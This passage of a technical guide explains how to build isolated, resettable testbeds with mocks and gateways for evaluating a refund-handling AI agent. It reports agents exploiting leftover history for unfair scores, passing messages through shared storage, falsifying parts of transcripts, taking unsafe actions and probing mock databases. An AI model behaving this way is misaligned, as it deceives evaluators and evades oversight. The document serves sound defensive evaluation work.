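Running in parallel saves money because the proxy has an hourly charge regardless of use. If the shop forgets to delete it, the proxy alone costs $900 in a 30-day month. Using Squid on a small machine instead would reduce the first total to about $31 but require some maintenance. Serving packages from a snapshot in the testbed would remove nearly all of the $12 in data charges, and Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists no charge for traffic between private addresses in the same zone.

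The cheapest arrangement has no outbound route. The harness runs on a machine in the office and reaches the run machines through Identity-Aware Proxy, a Google service that checks who is connecting. This needs one more inbound rule but no outbound proxy or NAT, so the bill falls to roughly the $22 for the run machines. It is also the most isolated of these options, so the shop should choose it unless the harness must run in the cloud.

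A firewall that inspects web traffic in depth costs more. Google's top tier costs $1.75 an hour per zone, or $1,260 a month if it stays on. Chaser Systems, which sells a competing product, quotes AWS's Network Firewall at $0.395 an hour per endpoint, or about $284 a month. Azure bills for its NAT gateway as soon as the customer creates it, according to Microsoft Azure's *Simplify outbound internet connectivity for virtual networks*.

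### Budgets and what an alert doesn't stop

The shop might set a $100 budget for the project, with alerts at $50 and $100. The alerts send messages but don't stop any machines. Google's billing data can arrive hours after the spending, so a runaway test may exceed the budget well before anyone gets an alert.

Quotas are a firmer limit because Google won't create machines beyond them. Fifty run machines and the harness use 104 virtual CPUs. With a regional quota of that size and only standard E2 machines, the shop can't spend more than about $84 a day on machines in that region, plus $30 for the proxy. It should leave the quotas for other regions and for GPUs at or near zero. Each run machine can also have a maximum running time, after which Google stops or deletes it even if the harness has crashed.

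The shop can connect the alert to a small program that detaches the project from its billing account. This shuts down the project's paid services and may destroy data, which would be reckless in production but is acceptable in a testbed that keeps its logs elsewhere. Because billing data is delayed, the project can still overspend before the program runs.

None of these limits covers model calls, which the model provider bills separately. An agent stuck in a loop can spend far more on model calls than on its $0.067-an-hour machine, so the shop should set a spending limit with the provider and a maximum number of steps in the harness.

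## Resetting storage and protecting credentials

A refund run leaves behind changes such as edited database rows, files in the agent's home folder and perhaps an installed package. If the next run starts with them, its result partly reflects the earlier run. A credential that the agent has copied may also keep working after the tester deletes everything else.

### How one run spoils the next

Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several runs fail together even when the agent isn't at fault. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history from earlier trials.

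A reset can fail because an operation from the last run hasn't finished. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls without a model, so only the test setup could change the results. Run A asked a service to write a value, which the service applied up to a quarter of a second later, and run B then used the same service. A's write changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs, all the pairs with a delay. No scores changed when each run had its own storage, or when the tester waited for the write to finish, restored the starting value and checked it. The researchers chose the delays, so these results don't show how common the problem is.

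In a review of the public documentation of ten agent tests, eight explicitly described resetting or deliberately keeping state, but six didn't report how they handled unfinished operations.

The grader can contaminate results too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The τ-bench scoring function works out the right answer by resetting the database and performing the correct actions, and it never restores the agent's changes. The first score is correct, but Chen's harness scored each run again and so graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this error lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

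Leftover data can reveal a test's answers. *SWE-Bench-Pro*, a coding benchmark, gives agents real projects as they stood before a particular fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that the benchmark's public containers can still hold later code history, which an agent can read with ordinary commands. *Glasseek* (2026) also counts access to previous agents' solution traces as answer leakage. The shop would have the same problem if the agent's image contained old transcripts or a list of expected refunds.

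Agents can also use shared storage to pass messages, as OpenAI's agents did through a package mirror. Resetting storage between runs doesn't prevent this when fifty runs happen at once, so each run needs storage that no other run can reach.

### What Docker keeps on the local machine

A container normally saves files in its writable layer, which sits on top of the read-only image. Docker deletes this layer only when the container is removed, so a tester who stops and restarts the agent's container gets the old files back.

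Volumes hold data outside the writable layer, and Docker's *Storage* explains that they outlast the containers that use them. The shop's Compose file doesn't declare any, but the official PostgreSQL image does, so Docker creates an anonymous volume for each run's database. The next run gets a new volume, so the old data doesn't contaminate it. But an ordinary `docker compose down` leaves the old volume on disk, so 1,000 runs would leave 1,000 databases. A named volume is riskier, because a later run that uses the same name gets the old data.

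Docker's in-memory mount, tmpfs, disappears when its container stops, so it suits a small test database. According to Docker's *tmpfs mounts*, the operating system may write the contents to a swap file on disk, which is a risk for secrets but matters little for made-up test orders.

If the tester shares a folder from the host, Docker's cleanup commands don't remove the agent's changes to it, so they stay there until someone deletes them. Anthropic suggests an overlay, which collects changes in a separate layer that the tester can inspect and discard. Shared folders can also expose credentials, so copying the few files a task needs into the image is usually safer.

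The build cache stores the results of steps from earlier image builds. Refund runs don't write to it, but a rebuild may reuse an old installation step, so the image can contain older packages than the tester expects. If agents build images on a shared Docker Engine, their runs share the cache.

Docker never deletes volumes automatically, because that could destroy data, and its cleanup commands differ in what they leave.

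| Command | Deletes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| `docker compose stop` | In-memory mounts | Containers, their files and all volumes |
| `docker compose rm` | Stopped containers and their writable layers | Volumes and networks |
| `docker compose down` | The project's containers and networks | Volumes, images and anything marked external |
| `docker compose down -v` | The same, plus the project's named and attached anonymous volumes | Images, shared folders and anything marked external |
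| `docker volume prune` | Unused anonymous volumes | Named volumes, unless the tester adds `--all` |
| `docker system prune` | Stopped containers, unused networks, untagged unused images and unused build cache | Volumes and tagged images |
| `sbx rm` | A Docker Sandbox's whole VM | Shared folders and the shared skills store |

`down -v` finds anonymous volumes through the containers attached to them. If the tester has already run `down` without `-v`, the containers are gone and only a prune will remove their volumes. The prune commands apply to the whole Docker Engine, so on a shared machine they may delete a colleague's stopped containers.

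Docker says that code running in Docker Sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, and advises checking the clipboard before pasting.

### Disks, buckets and projects in the cloud

Deleting a cloud machine removes less than people often expect. The table gives Google Cloud's usual defaults, but providers change them, so the tester should check the settings on the actual resources.

| Resource | After deletion | Automatic expiry |
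|---|---|---|
| Boot disk | Disappears with its machine | A maximum running time that ends in deletion |
| Disk created separately, then attached | Remains when the machine goes, and still costs money | None |
| Disk snapshot | Remains when the disk goes | A retention period, for scheduled snapshots |
| File in a storage bucket | Recoverable for 7 days | A rule that deletes files above a certain age |
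| Ordinary logs | Remain for 30 days when the machine goes | An adjustable retention period |
| Logs of administrators' changes | Remain for 400 days when the machine goes | Fixed |
| Project | Recoverable for 30 days | None |

The recovery periods protect against accidents, but deleted data may still exist until they end. If a run accidentally copied real customer data into a bucket, the shop would still have to deal with the recoverable copy after deleting the data. The shop can turn off the recovery period for a bucket that holds only test data.

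The shop could reset the testbed by restoring a snapshot or by destroying the whole project. Restoring a snapshot returns a disk to an earlier state within minutes. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, reverts its virtual machine to a snapshot for each task, according to Casheekar and Tangirala. But this doesn't undo changes outside the machine, such as those to a bucket, an account or another service, and it brings back any mistake or old password the snapshot contains.

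Destroying the project removes far more, including its buckets, service accounts, firewall rules and any resources the tester has forgotten. Doing this after every run would be too slow and cumbersome. Google doesn't allow anyone to reuse a project's ID, so commands that mention `refund-testbed` would need a new name each time, and projects awaiting deletion can count against the customer's quota. The shop should create a machine from the clean `refund-runner` image for each run, delete it afterwards, and destroy the project when the series of tests ends. Destroying the project doesn't remove anything outside it, such as an account that an agent opened on a public website.

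### Keeping the record

To keep a record of the run, the harness has to save it outside the testbed before cleanup destroys the testbed's state. On a local machine, the harness can write to a folder that no container mounts. In the cloud, it can write to a bucket in a separate project, using a role that can create files but not read, replace or delete them. A retention rule on the bucket can prevent early deletion. The run machines don't need access to the bucket, because the harness collects their output over the connection it already uses to send commands.

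The agent shouldn't be able to read the store, since old transcripts may contain solutions. It also shouldn't be able to alter the store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the OpenAI incident, reports that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A transcript stored safely outside the sandbox can still contain misleading output from inside it, so the shop should compare the transcript with the mock and proxy logs.

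Saving only the final state can miss actions that are later undone. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that creates a forbidden folder, which a later cleanup step removes. The transcript records only that the script ran, and the final files show no trace of the folder. The paper's system checks selected facts about the environment throughout the run, which adds much less overhead than recording everything. The shop's mocks can do something similar by logging each refund and email request as it arrives.

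In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) used a thorough version of this routine for 6,560 runs. Each run had a new container, workspace and record folder, and any code repository it used had its own project. At the end they exported the agent's work, its transcript, the state changes and the services' records, and graded each run only on its own records. Their containers kept public internet access, though, so the setup is a better model for resets than for network isolation.

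### Credentials that end with the run

Every credential in the testbed should belong to a test-only account. A live key with reduced permissions is a poor substitute, because it still gives access to real customers' data and a colleague may later widen its permissions. Zhou and colleagues used only invented or controlled credentials.

Tokens should also expire soon after the run. For a 20-minute run, a 30-minute lifetime is plenty. This limits the damage if a token ends up in a transcript, which can happen when an agent prints its environment variables. Expiry won't help if the agent can use the token to create a new password or account, so the test identity shouldn't have permission to do that.

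If each run has its own identity, operators can trace a request to one run and cut that run off without stopping the others. The shop's harness could generate a random payment key for each run and give it to both the agent and the mock. If a key from run 12 appears in run 30, the two runs are sharing something they shouldn't.

Some agents need a real key, most often for the model provider when the agent's program runs inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to each request:

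1. The agent's program sends a request without a key.
2. The proxy checks whether the run may contact that destination.
3. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and logs it.

The proxy has to change requests, so it must decrypt any that are encrypted. Some programs avoid this by letting the tester change the address they call. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting, for example, sends its model calls unencrypted to the proxy, which then makes the encrypted connection to Anthropic. For other services, a custom tool outside the sandbox can make the authenticated request. The proxy in Docker Sandboxes adds keys only to requests from programs that use its proxy settings.

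This arrangement stops the agent from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but the agent can still do anything the key permits. If the proxy added the shop's live payment key to every request to the payment company, the agent could refund real customers without having the key. Forwarding a developer's SSH agent has the same weakness. The tester therefore has to limit the key's permissions or have the proxy refuse operations that the task doesn't need.

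The refund agent's harness runs outside the sandbox, so the model key never enters it. The agent needs only the test database's password and the random key for the mock payment service.

### One run from start to finish

The shop first changes the `db` entry in its Compose file, so that the database is in memory and starts with the same invented orders each time:

```yaml
  db:
    image: postgres:18
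    environment:
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: test-only
    tmpfs: [/var/lib/postgresql]
    configs:
      - source: seed
        target: /docker-entrypoint-initdb.d/seed.sql
    healthcheck:
      test: pg_isready -h 127.0.0.1 -U postgres
      interval: 2s
      retries: 30
    networks: [sandbox]
```

It also adds a `seed` entry containing the line `file: ./seed.sql` under the existing `configs` at the bottom of the file. PostgreSQL runs `seed.sql` whenever it starts with an empty data folder. The health check lets Docker report when the database is ready.

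One run then looks like this, where `refund-harness` and `await-refunds` are programs the shop writes itself:

```
mkdir -p /records/run1
docker compose -p run1 up -d --wait
./refund-harness run1 > /records/run1/transcript.jsonl

docker compose -p run1 kill agent
./await-refunds run1
docker compose -p run1 exec -T db pg_dump -U postgres > /records/run1/db.sql
docker compose -p run1 logs -t > /records/run1/services.log
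docker diff run1-agent-1 > /records/run1/files.txt

docker compose -p run1 down -v --remove-orphans
```

Before giving the agent its task, the harness checks that the database has the expected number of orders and no refunds from an earlier run. It stops if either check fails.

When the task ends, `kill` stops everything in the agent's container, including background processes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) similarly halts the agent before starting the environment that grades the agent's work. That environment has the same network address as the one the agent used, so a leftover process could otherwise connect to it.

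`await-refunds` waits until the mock payment service has no pending refunds. Without this step, the shop might record a failure for a refund that succeeds a second later. Casheekar and Tangirala's replay recorded 50 successes in 200 runs when it scored immediately, and 200 when it waited.

The next three commands save the database, the services' logs and a list of files that changed in the agent's container. The database has to keep running until then, because its contents vanish when it stops. The final command deletes the containers, the networks and any volumes. Three more commands check that it worked:

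```
docker ps -aq --filter label=com.docker.compose.project=run1
docker network ls -q --filter label=com.docker.compose.project=run1
docker volume ls -q --filter dangling=true
```

Each command should print nothing. The last one lists volumes that no container is using, so on a machine reserved for these tests, any volume it lists is a leftover. These commands check only Docker, so the harness has to separately clear and check any shared folder the agent has and any agent memory stored by the model provider.

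In the cloud, the harness runs the same steps on the run machine, copies the records out and then deletes the machine. It should wait for Google to confirm the deletion, then list the project's disks to make sure none remain.

Starting afresh adds little time. If it adds 15 seconds to each run, 1,000 runs take about four more hours one after another, or about 17 more minutes with 15 running at once. Each run uses a different project name, so after a puzzling failure the tester can skip the last command and keep the stopped containers for inspection.

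## Replacing dangerous operations with mocks

A sealed testbed is of little use for testing a refund agent if the agent can't issue refunds in it. For each operation, the tester has to decide whether the agent gets the real service, the provider's test version, a mock, or no access.

### Sorting operations by danger

Whether to mock an operation depends on whether anyone can undo it, who a mistake would harm and how much it would cost. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes. An R0 call changes nothing. After an R1 call, the caller can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change. An R2 call can be remedied at a known, limited cost. Correcting an R3 mistake requires another person or an outside process, and R4 mistakes are permanent. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect.

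Sending email belongs in R4. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also treats it as irreversible, because the software that sent the email can't restore the earlier state by itself.

Refunds are harder to classify. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, lets staff cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in a web dashboard (*Refund and cancel payments*). *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent's action can be reversed, treats an action with a time-limited reversal as reversible only until the time runs out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists moving funds as irreversible. Treating all refunds as irreversible suits a testbed better, since nobody may notice a wrong refund in time to cancel it. Even correct refunds are expensive to test with real money, because 1,000 successful runs at $40 each would cost $40,000.

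The shop's operations might look like this:

| Operation | Class | Who suffers from a mistake | In the testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | R0 | Nobody, if the orders are invented | Real PostgreSQL with test data |
| Look up a payment | R0 | Nobody, in a test account | Provider's test mode, or a mock |
| Mark a message as read | R1 | Staff who then overlook it | Mock mailbox |
| Install an approved package | R1 | Nobody outside the run | Package snapshot |
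| Issue a refund | R3, soon R4 | The shop, up to the price of the order | Mock |
| Send an email | R4 | The customer | Mock that records the message |
| Change the shop's bank details | R4 | The shop, for all its income | Block |

A mock is useful when the task requires an operation that would affect people or systems outside the testbed. If the task doesn't require the operation, blocking it is less work, and logging the refusal still records the agent's attempt. Software such as PostgreSQL can be real if the testbed has its own copy and nothing the agent does with it has effects outside the run.

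Assigning these classes takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI's help. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. This wasn't an independent check, but two people at the shop could easily disagree in the same way. Choosing the higher class does little harm in a testbed.

Undoing a mistake can also do damage. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's cases where a colleague had edited a file after a copy was saved, restoring the copy erased the colleague's edit. A nightly backup is therefore a poor reason to let agents write to a shared database.

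### What a provider's test mode offers

Some providers run a test version of their service. Stripe's *Testing use cases* describes test accounts in which the API simulates payments and refunds without moving money through a bank. Because only the API key separates test requests from live ones, a proxy outside the sandbox should replace whatever key the agent sends with the test key.

Every Stripe account includes an older test mode that shares some settings with live payments, so changing a shared setting can affect real customers. The newer test accounts have separate settings, and Stripe's *Sandboxes* recommends using one test account for development and another for automated tests.

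A business can have only five of these newer accounts, so fifty simultaneous runs would have to share them, and one run could affect another that uses the same card number. Deleting the test data makes an account temporarily unusable, so the shop can't reset it after every run. Stripe also says its test environment isn't intended for load testing. The shop should probably use a test account to check its mock and do a few final runs, and use the mock for the other 1,000.

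### Five kinds of stand-in

| Kind | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Returns "refund succeeded" every time | Accepts the same refund twice; the balance never changes |
| Stateful fake | Records each refund and updates the balance | Rules that its author didn't know or got wrong |
| Recorded traffic | Returns the saved reply to the most similar earlier request | Requests that nobody recorded, especially errors |
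| Cloud emulator | Imitates a managed service, such as a message queue, on the tester's machine | Permissions, quotas and delays, which emulators often omit |
| Language model | Writes a reply from a description of the service | Exact values and hidden rules |

*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) compared recorded traffic and a language model as mocks on 110 scenarios from three small software systems. In one of them, a payment service declines charges above $100. Replayed traffic approved a $100.01 charge because the recordings contained no declined payment.

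Replay returned the right values in at most 1% of scenarios. The test put replay at a disadvantage, because most of the recordings lacked the content of the replies and the scenarios emphasised errors and edge cases. However, a more advanced replay method that did have real replies reached only 7%.

The language model scored 93% when it could read the service's source code, but 18% when it couldn't. Stronger models fixed only 11 of 90 failures, whereas one example reply for each kind of request raised the score to 40%. The shop can't read its payment company's source code, so the lower figures apply, and they are too low for refunds. Zhang's costs work out to roughly 1.2 cents a request, so ten payment requests in each of the shop's 1,000 runs would cost about $120. The simulator also needs a connection to its model provider, which makes it another service with outside access.

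Simulating tools with a language model is more attractive when an agent has hundreds of them. As *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) points out, executable environments change state faithfully but cover only what someone has implemented. *MCP-Persona* (2026) takes a middle course by having a model write a Python imitation of each tool from recorded calls, including failed ones. The tester can read and correct the imitation, which runs without a model during the test. The shop could make its stateful fake this way, using the provider's documentation and replies from a test account.

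### Three hybrid designs

The simplest hybrid is the Compose file, which locally runs the agent, a real database, and mocks for the mailbox, payments and email. It needs no outside connection and resets completely. It suits most of the shop's runs but can't reveal problems with cloud permissions or quotas.

A second design puts the agent in the cloud project and gives it real managed services, such as a database and file storage, while payments and email remain mocks. The agent then encounters real permission errors and delays. This design needs a firewall exception for each managed service, and it takes longer to reset because the services keep data outside the run machine. It is worthwhile if the finished agent will use those services.

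In the third design, the agent sends its payment requests to a gateway outside the sandbox. The gateway forwards reads to a real service and diverts writes to a fake one. This gives the agent a large, realistic set of records that the tester doesn't have to rebuild.

The gateway should read from a test account with invented payments, not a live account. The test account could safely accept the writes too, but then the runs would change each other's data. With diverted writes, all fifty runs read the same account, and each has its own set of changes. A run can be reset by deleting its changes.

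### The gateway's rule

In the pseudocode below, `request.key` is an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment company recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

```
RULES = {
    "GET /payments/{id}":  READ,
    "GET /refunds/{id}":   READ,
    "GET /balance":        READ,
    "POST /refunds":       WRITE,
}

handle(run, request):
    log(run, request)
    rule = RULES.match(request)

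    if rule == READ and request has no unexpected parameters:
        if this run's fake created the object:
            return fake.read(run, request)
        real = forward(request, key = READ_ONLY_TEST_KEY)
        return fake.add_changes(run, request, real)

    if rule == WRITE:
        return fake.refund(run, request)        # never forwarded

    return error(403, "This operation is not available.")

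fake.refund(run, request):
    old = saved reply for (run, request.key), if there is a key
    if old exists and old.parameters != request.parameters:
        return error(400, "This key belongs to a different request.")
    if old exists:
        return old.reply

    left = amount paid - all refunds, real and fake
    if request.amount > left:
        reply = error(400, "The refund exceeds the amount left.")
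    else:
        reply = record_refund(run, request)

    save reply and parameters under (run, request.key), if there is a key
    if the test plan calls for a timeout:
        close the connection and stop
    return reply
```

The gateway returns an error for any operation missing from `RULES`, so it fails closed. Waghmare and Sufi apply the same principle by treating unrecognised calls as R4. If the fake crashes, the gateway should also return an error and never forward the write. The read-only key protects against mistakes in `RULES`, because the payment company would refuse a refund that the gateway forwarded by accident.

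The tester should write the list by hand. Some services use POST for harmless searches, so the HTTP method alone doesn't show whether a request changes anything. Tools' own labels aren't reliable either. In Waghmare and Sufi's comparison, ten tools labeled read-only had a draft rating of irreversible.

Reads need limits too, because an agent can send data out in a request that only fetches something. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs. A rule that paused only writes caught 18 of the 29 attack actions they could identify. Another rule caught all 29 by also pausing, once the agent had read some data, any request that could carry data out. The gateway therefore checks a read's parameters and forwards it to only one service.

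The error message should make clear that the operation isn't available, so the agent can report the problem. If a task legitimately needs the operation, the tester can add it to the list and the fake.

### One refund through the gateway

Suppose a customer paid $100 for an order that included a $40 kettle, and the test account has $5,000 available. In the test plan, the first refund request times out.

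| Step | Agent's request | What the gateway does | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the payment | Forwards the request | $100 paid, nothing refunded |
| 2 | Refund $40 with key `ticket-52-kettle` | Records the refund, then closes the connection | None |
| 3 | Repeat the request with the same key | Finds the saved reply | $40 refund succeeded |
| 4 | Read the payment | Forwards the request and adds the refund | $100 paid, $40 refunded |
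| 5 | Read the balance | Forwards the request and subtracts $40 | $4,960 available |

After step 2, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises repeating such a request with the same key and parameters within 24 hours. The tester should also try a timeout that occurs before the fake records anything. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases and should respond the same way.

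A new key in step 3 would create a second refund. The fake would accept it, as the real company would, because the $80 total is less than the customer paid. This can happen even when the model behaves normally. Payment libraries often generate the keys themselves and reuse them in automatic retries, but if the model calls `issue_refund` again, the library may treat the call as a new operation. The shop's tool can prevent this by deriving the key from the support ticket and the item.

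Without the subtraction in step 5, the agent would read a balance of $5,000. It might reasonably conclude that the refund had failed and issue another, and the tester would blame the agent for an error in the gateway. Every read that a refund affects has to reflect it, including lists of refunds and monthly totals.

A realistic fake also needs some less obvious rules. Stripe keeps a card refund pending if the available balance is too low, and a refund can fail up to 30 days later, which returns the money to the shop's balance. A 20-minute run is too short for such a late failure, but the starting data can include an old refund that failed. Stripe can also email the customer about a refund. If the shop uses that feature, the fake should add the message to the mock email log, so that the tester can see when the customer would get two emails about the same refund.

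### Contract tests

Payment companies change their APIs, so a mock that was accurate at first can stop matching the real service. *Contract Test* (2011), on Martin Fowler's website, recommends running everyday tests against the mock and periodically running separate tests that compare it with the real service. *how i write contract tests* (2015) suggests writing one set of tests and running it against both. These tests can run against the mock with every build and less often against the real service, where they may be slow or cost money.

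The shop's contract tests could run each of these steps on the fake and on a Stripe test account reserved for the purpose:

1. Refund $40 of a $100 payment, then read the payment and the balance.
2. Repeat the refund with the same key, then send the same key with a different amount.
3. Try to refund another $70, then repeat that request with its own key.
4. Read a refund that doesn't exist.

The tests compare status codes, field names, types and amounts, but ignore values that normally differ, such as IDs and times. They should run outside the testbed, before each series of runs and perhaps weekly in between. If the provider renames a field, the test fails and the shop updates the fake.

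These tests can also clarify behavior that the documentation leaves unclear. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves errors that occur after a request begins executing, but not errors from invalid parameters. It isn't obvious which kind of error an excessive refund causes. The pseudocode saves the error, and step 3 would show whether Stripe does too.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) used contract tests on a larger scale in *ClawsBench*. They built mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They recorded 169 requests and replies from real accounts, wrote 328 automated tests and found 11 recurring kinds of bug. In the most common kind, the mock returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. An agent tested on such a mock could come to rely on information it wouldn't get in production.

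Contract tests check only the situations that their author thought of. A provider's test account also differs from the live service, since no bank processes the refund. For services inside a company, Thoughtworks' *consumer driven contract testing* recommends giving the tests to the team that runs the real service, so the team can check whether a planned change would break anything. A payment company is unlikely to run these tests for a small shop, but the shop's own developers could run them for the order database.

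### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

Hostnames invented for mocks and email addresses invented for fictional customers may belong to someone, as Anthropic found with the fictional target that shared its name with a real website.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has reserved several names for tests and examples. Nobody can register a domain ending in `.example`, `.test` or `.invalid`. The names `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org` are also reserved, but `example.com` has a real web page, so these three endings are better for anything an agent might contact. The shop could name an invented supplier `northfield-kettles.example` and a customer `maria@customer.example`. If an email to Maria left the testbed, no mail server could deliver it.

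Fictional public addresses can come from the reserved IPv4 ranges 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24, or from the reserved IPv6 range 2001:db8::/32. Private addresses, such as those beginning with 10, are a poor choice for an invented outside company because a printer or server in the office may use the same address.

In the Compose file, the mocks can answer to reserved names on the internal network:

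```yaml
  mocks:
    image: refund-mocks:test
    networks:
      sandbox:
        aliases: [payments.example, mail.example]
```

Using the payment company's real hostname as the alias would let existing code work unchanged. But if someone later ran that code on an ordinary network without the alias, it would contact the real company. With `payments.example`, the lookup would fail instead.

A made-up company with a reserved domain may still share its name with a real firm. An agent with web search could look up "Northfield Kettles" and find one, so the tester should search for the name first. The tester should also avoid real phone and card numbers. In North America, 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction, and payment companies publish card numbers that work only in test accounts.

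### How recent benchmarks host their services

In ClawsBench, each mock is a separate program with its own database. The benchmark restores the database from a snapshot before each of its 44 tasks and checks what changed afterward. With full instructions, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of the safety trials, depending on the model and harness. These actions included forwarding confidential information and deleting protected emails, which would have done harm on live accounts.

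Some agents also tried to open a mock's database directly. File permissions stopped every attempt in 7,224 trials, and the agents went back to using the API. The shop's mocks run in a separate container, so the agent cannot access their files.

According to Li and colleagues, three other benchmarks from 2026, Agent-Diff, ASTRA-bench and EnterpriseOps-Gym, also use mock services with databases. Of these three, EnterpriseOps-Gym has the most tools, with 512 across eight services. WorkArena++ (2025) instead has agents work in ServiceNow, a commercial system for managing office tasks, so it is closer to the hybrid with real managed services. Zhou and colleagues provided their own web, mail, messaging and API services.

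*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to simulate its tools because live ones limit the number of requests, could change real customers' data and often have no isolated test version. The simulator receives the tools' formats and records of past use, checks the agent's inputs and can produce failures on demand. Simulation makes it easy to cover many support tools, but Zhang's results suggest such a simulator may miss rules it can't observe.

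*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that mocks are a sufficient substitute for real services because what an agent has to do, such as choosing a tool and filling in its parameters, depends on the interface and not on the software behind it. This is convincing for a simple email request but less so for refunds, where the agent has to respond to limits and delays that exist only on the server.

ClawEnvKit's mocks return an error for 25% of calls, either "too many requests" or a server error, to test whether agents can recover. When Stripe rejects a refund request for exceeding a rate limit, it hasn't begun the refund, but when a request ends in a server error, Stripe may already have refunded the customer. The shop's mock should therefore sometimes record the refund before it returns a server error.

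## How realism differs between local, cloud and mocked testbeds

A test of the refund agent is useful only if the agent would behave similarly in production. No testbed matches production in every way, and one that matches closely in one respect may differ in another. For example, the shop's test database runs the same PostgreSQL program as the live one, but nobody else is using it.

### Six parts of realism

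The table divides realism into six parts that a tester can check separately. "Local" means real programs in containers on one machine, "cloud" means a provider's managed services in a separate project, and "mocked" means any stand-in, wherever it runs. Most testbeds mix the three, so the tester can choose a column for each service.

| Part | Local | Cloud | Mocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services and permissions | Medium: the database is real, but no cloud provider checks roles or quotas | High: the provider enforces the same rules as in production | Low to medium: the mock enforces only the rules its author knew |
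| Data | Medium: the tester can load any invented records, but they lack real customers' odd mistakes | Medium: the records are just as invented, though there is room for far more of them | Low to medium: replies contain only the fields and cases that someone wrote |
| Delay and faults | Low: traffic stays on one machine, so replies are fast and rarely fail | High for everyday delays, because requests cross a real network; rare faults stay rare | Adjustable: the mock can delay or fail any call, but the pattern is a guess |
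| Scale | Low: about 15 runs share one machine | High: fifty runs at once encounter real quotas | Medium: a mock can answer many calls, but its limits are made up |
| Other users | Low: the agent is alone unless the tester scripts someone else | Low: a separate project has no customers or colleagues in it either | Medium: a mock can change an order mid-run, but only as scripted |
| Consequences | Low: cleanup removes every effect | Low: the shop pays a real bill, but no customer gains or loses money | Low: no money moves, though the log records what would have happened |

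A cloud project is the most realistic testbed for permissions, everyday delays and scale. It is no more realistic than a laptop for other users or consequences, because the tester has deliberately separated it from both. The shop shouldn't try to make the bottom row more realistic, since the testbed's purpose is to ensure that a wrong refund costs nobody anything.

### Failures that only one kind reveals

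A cloud testbed can produce permission and rate-limit errors that a local one may not. Suppose a shop's finished agent will save receipts in a cloud storage bucket. On a laptop, it writes them to a folder without errors. In the cloud, its role may let it create files but not replace them, so saving a second receipt for the same order causes a permission error. The agent might report the error, choose another filename or look for a credential with wider permissions, and the shop would want to know which. When fifty runs share a quota, the provider also refuses some of their calls, and an agent that retries at once makes the problem worse. A mock can return both kinds of error, but only in the cases its author anticipated.

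A local testbed is best for repeating a test under controlled conditions. If the agent refunds the wrong order in one run out of 50, a tester who does 20 runs has about a 67% chance of missing the error. With 200 runs, which one machine can finish in under five hours, the chance falls below 2%. A cloud testbed can do more runs at once, but its delays and quotas may vary from day to day, so the effect of a small change to the prompt is harder to isolate.

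Mocks are best for testing rare faults. Suppose the payment company issues a refund but loses the reply once in every 10,000 requests. If each of the shop's 1,000 runs makes ten payment requests, the series would include one such fault on average, with about a 37% chance of including none. A mock can produce the fault in every run. The shop should report those runs separately, because an agent's success rate under constant faults isn't an estimate of its success rate in production.

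### Simulated customers and real ones

When an agent test includes a customer, a language model usually plays the part. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this substitution in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then gave the same parts to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with a simulated customer.

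The simulators were easier to serve than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also gave more details at once and complained less. A real customer might write only "my kettle's broken", leaving the agent to work out which order they mean.

More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating the customer. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. A prompt that drew on the study's findings lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6 in a 50-task trial. These models are now old, so a current one may do better, but the shop would have to check.

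*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On τ-bench's retail tasks, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the results. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

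People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score, which checks the final state of the database. They judged 71% of the runs scored as failures to be successes, and a third of those scored as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement may reflect flaws in the scoring, but customers aren't neutral judges either, since they may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The shop should therefore keep its database check and record customers' opinions separately.

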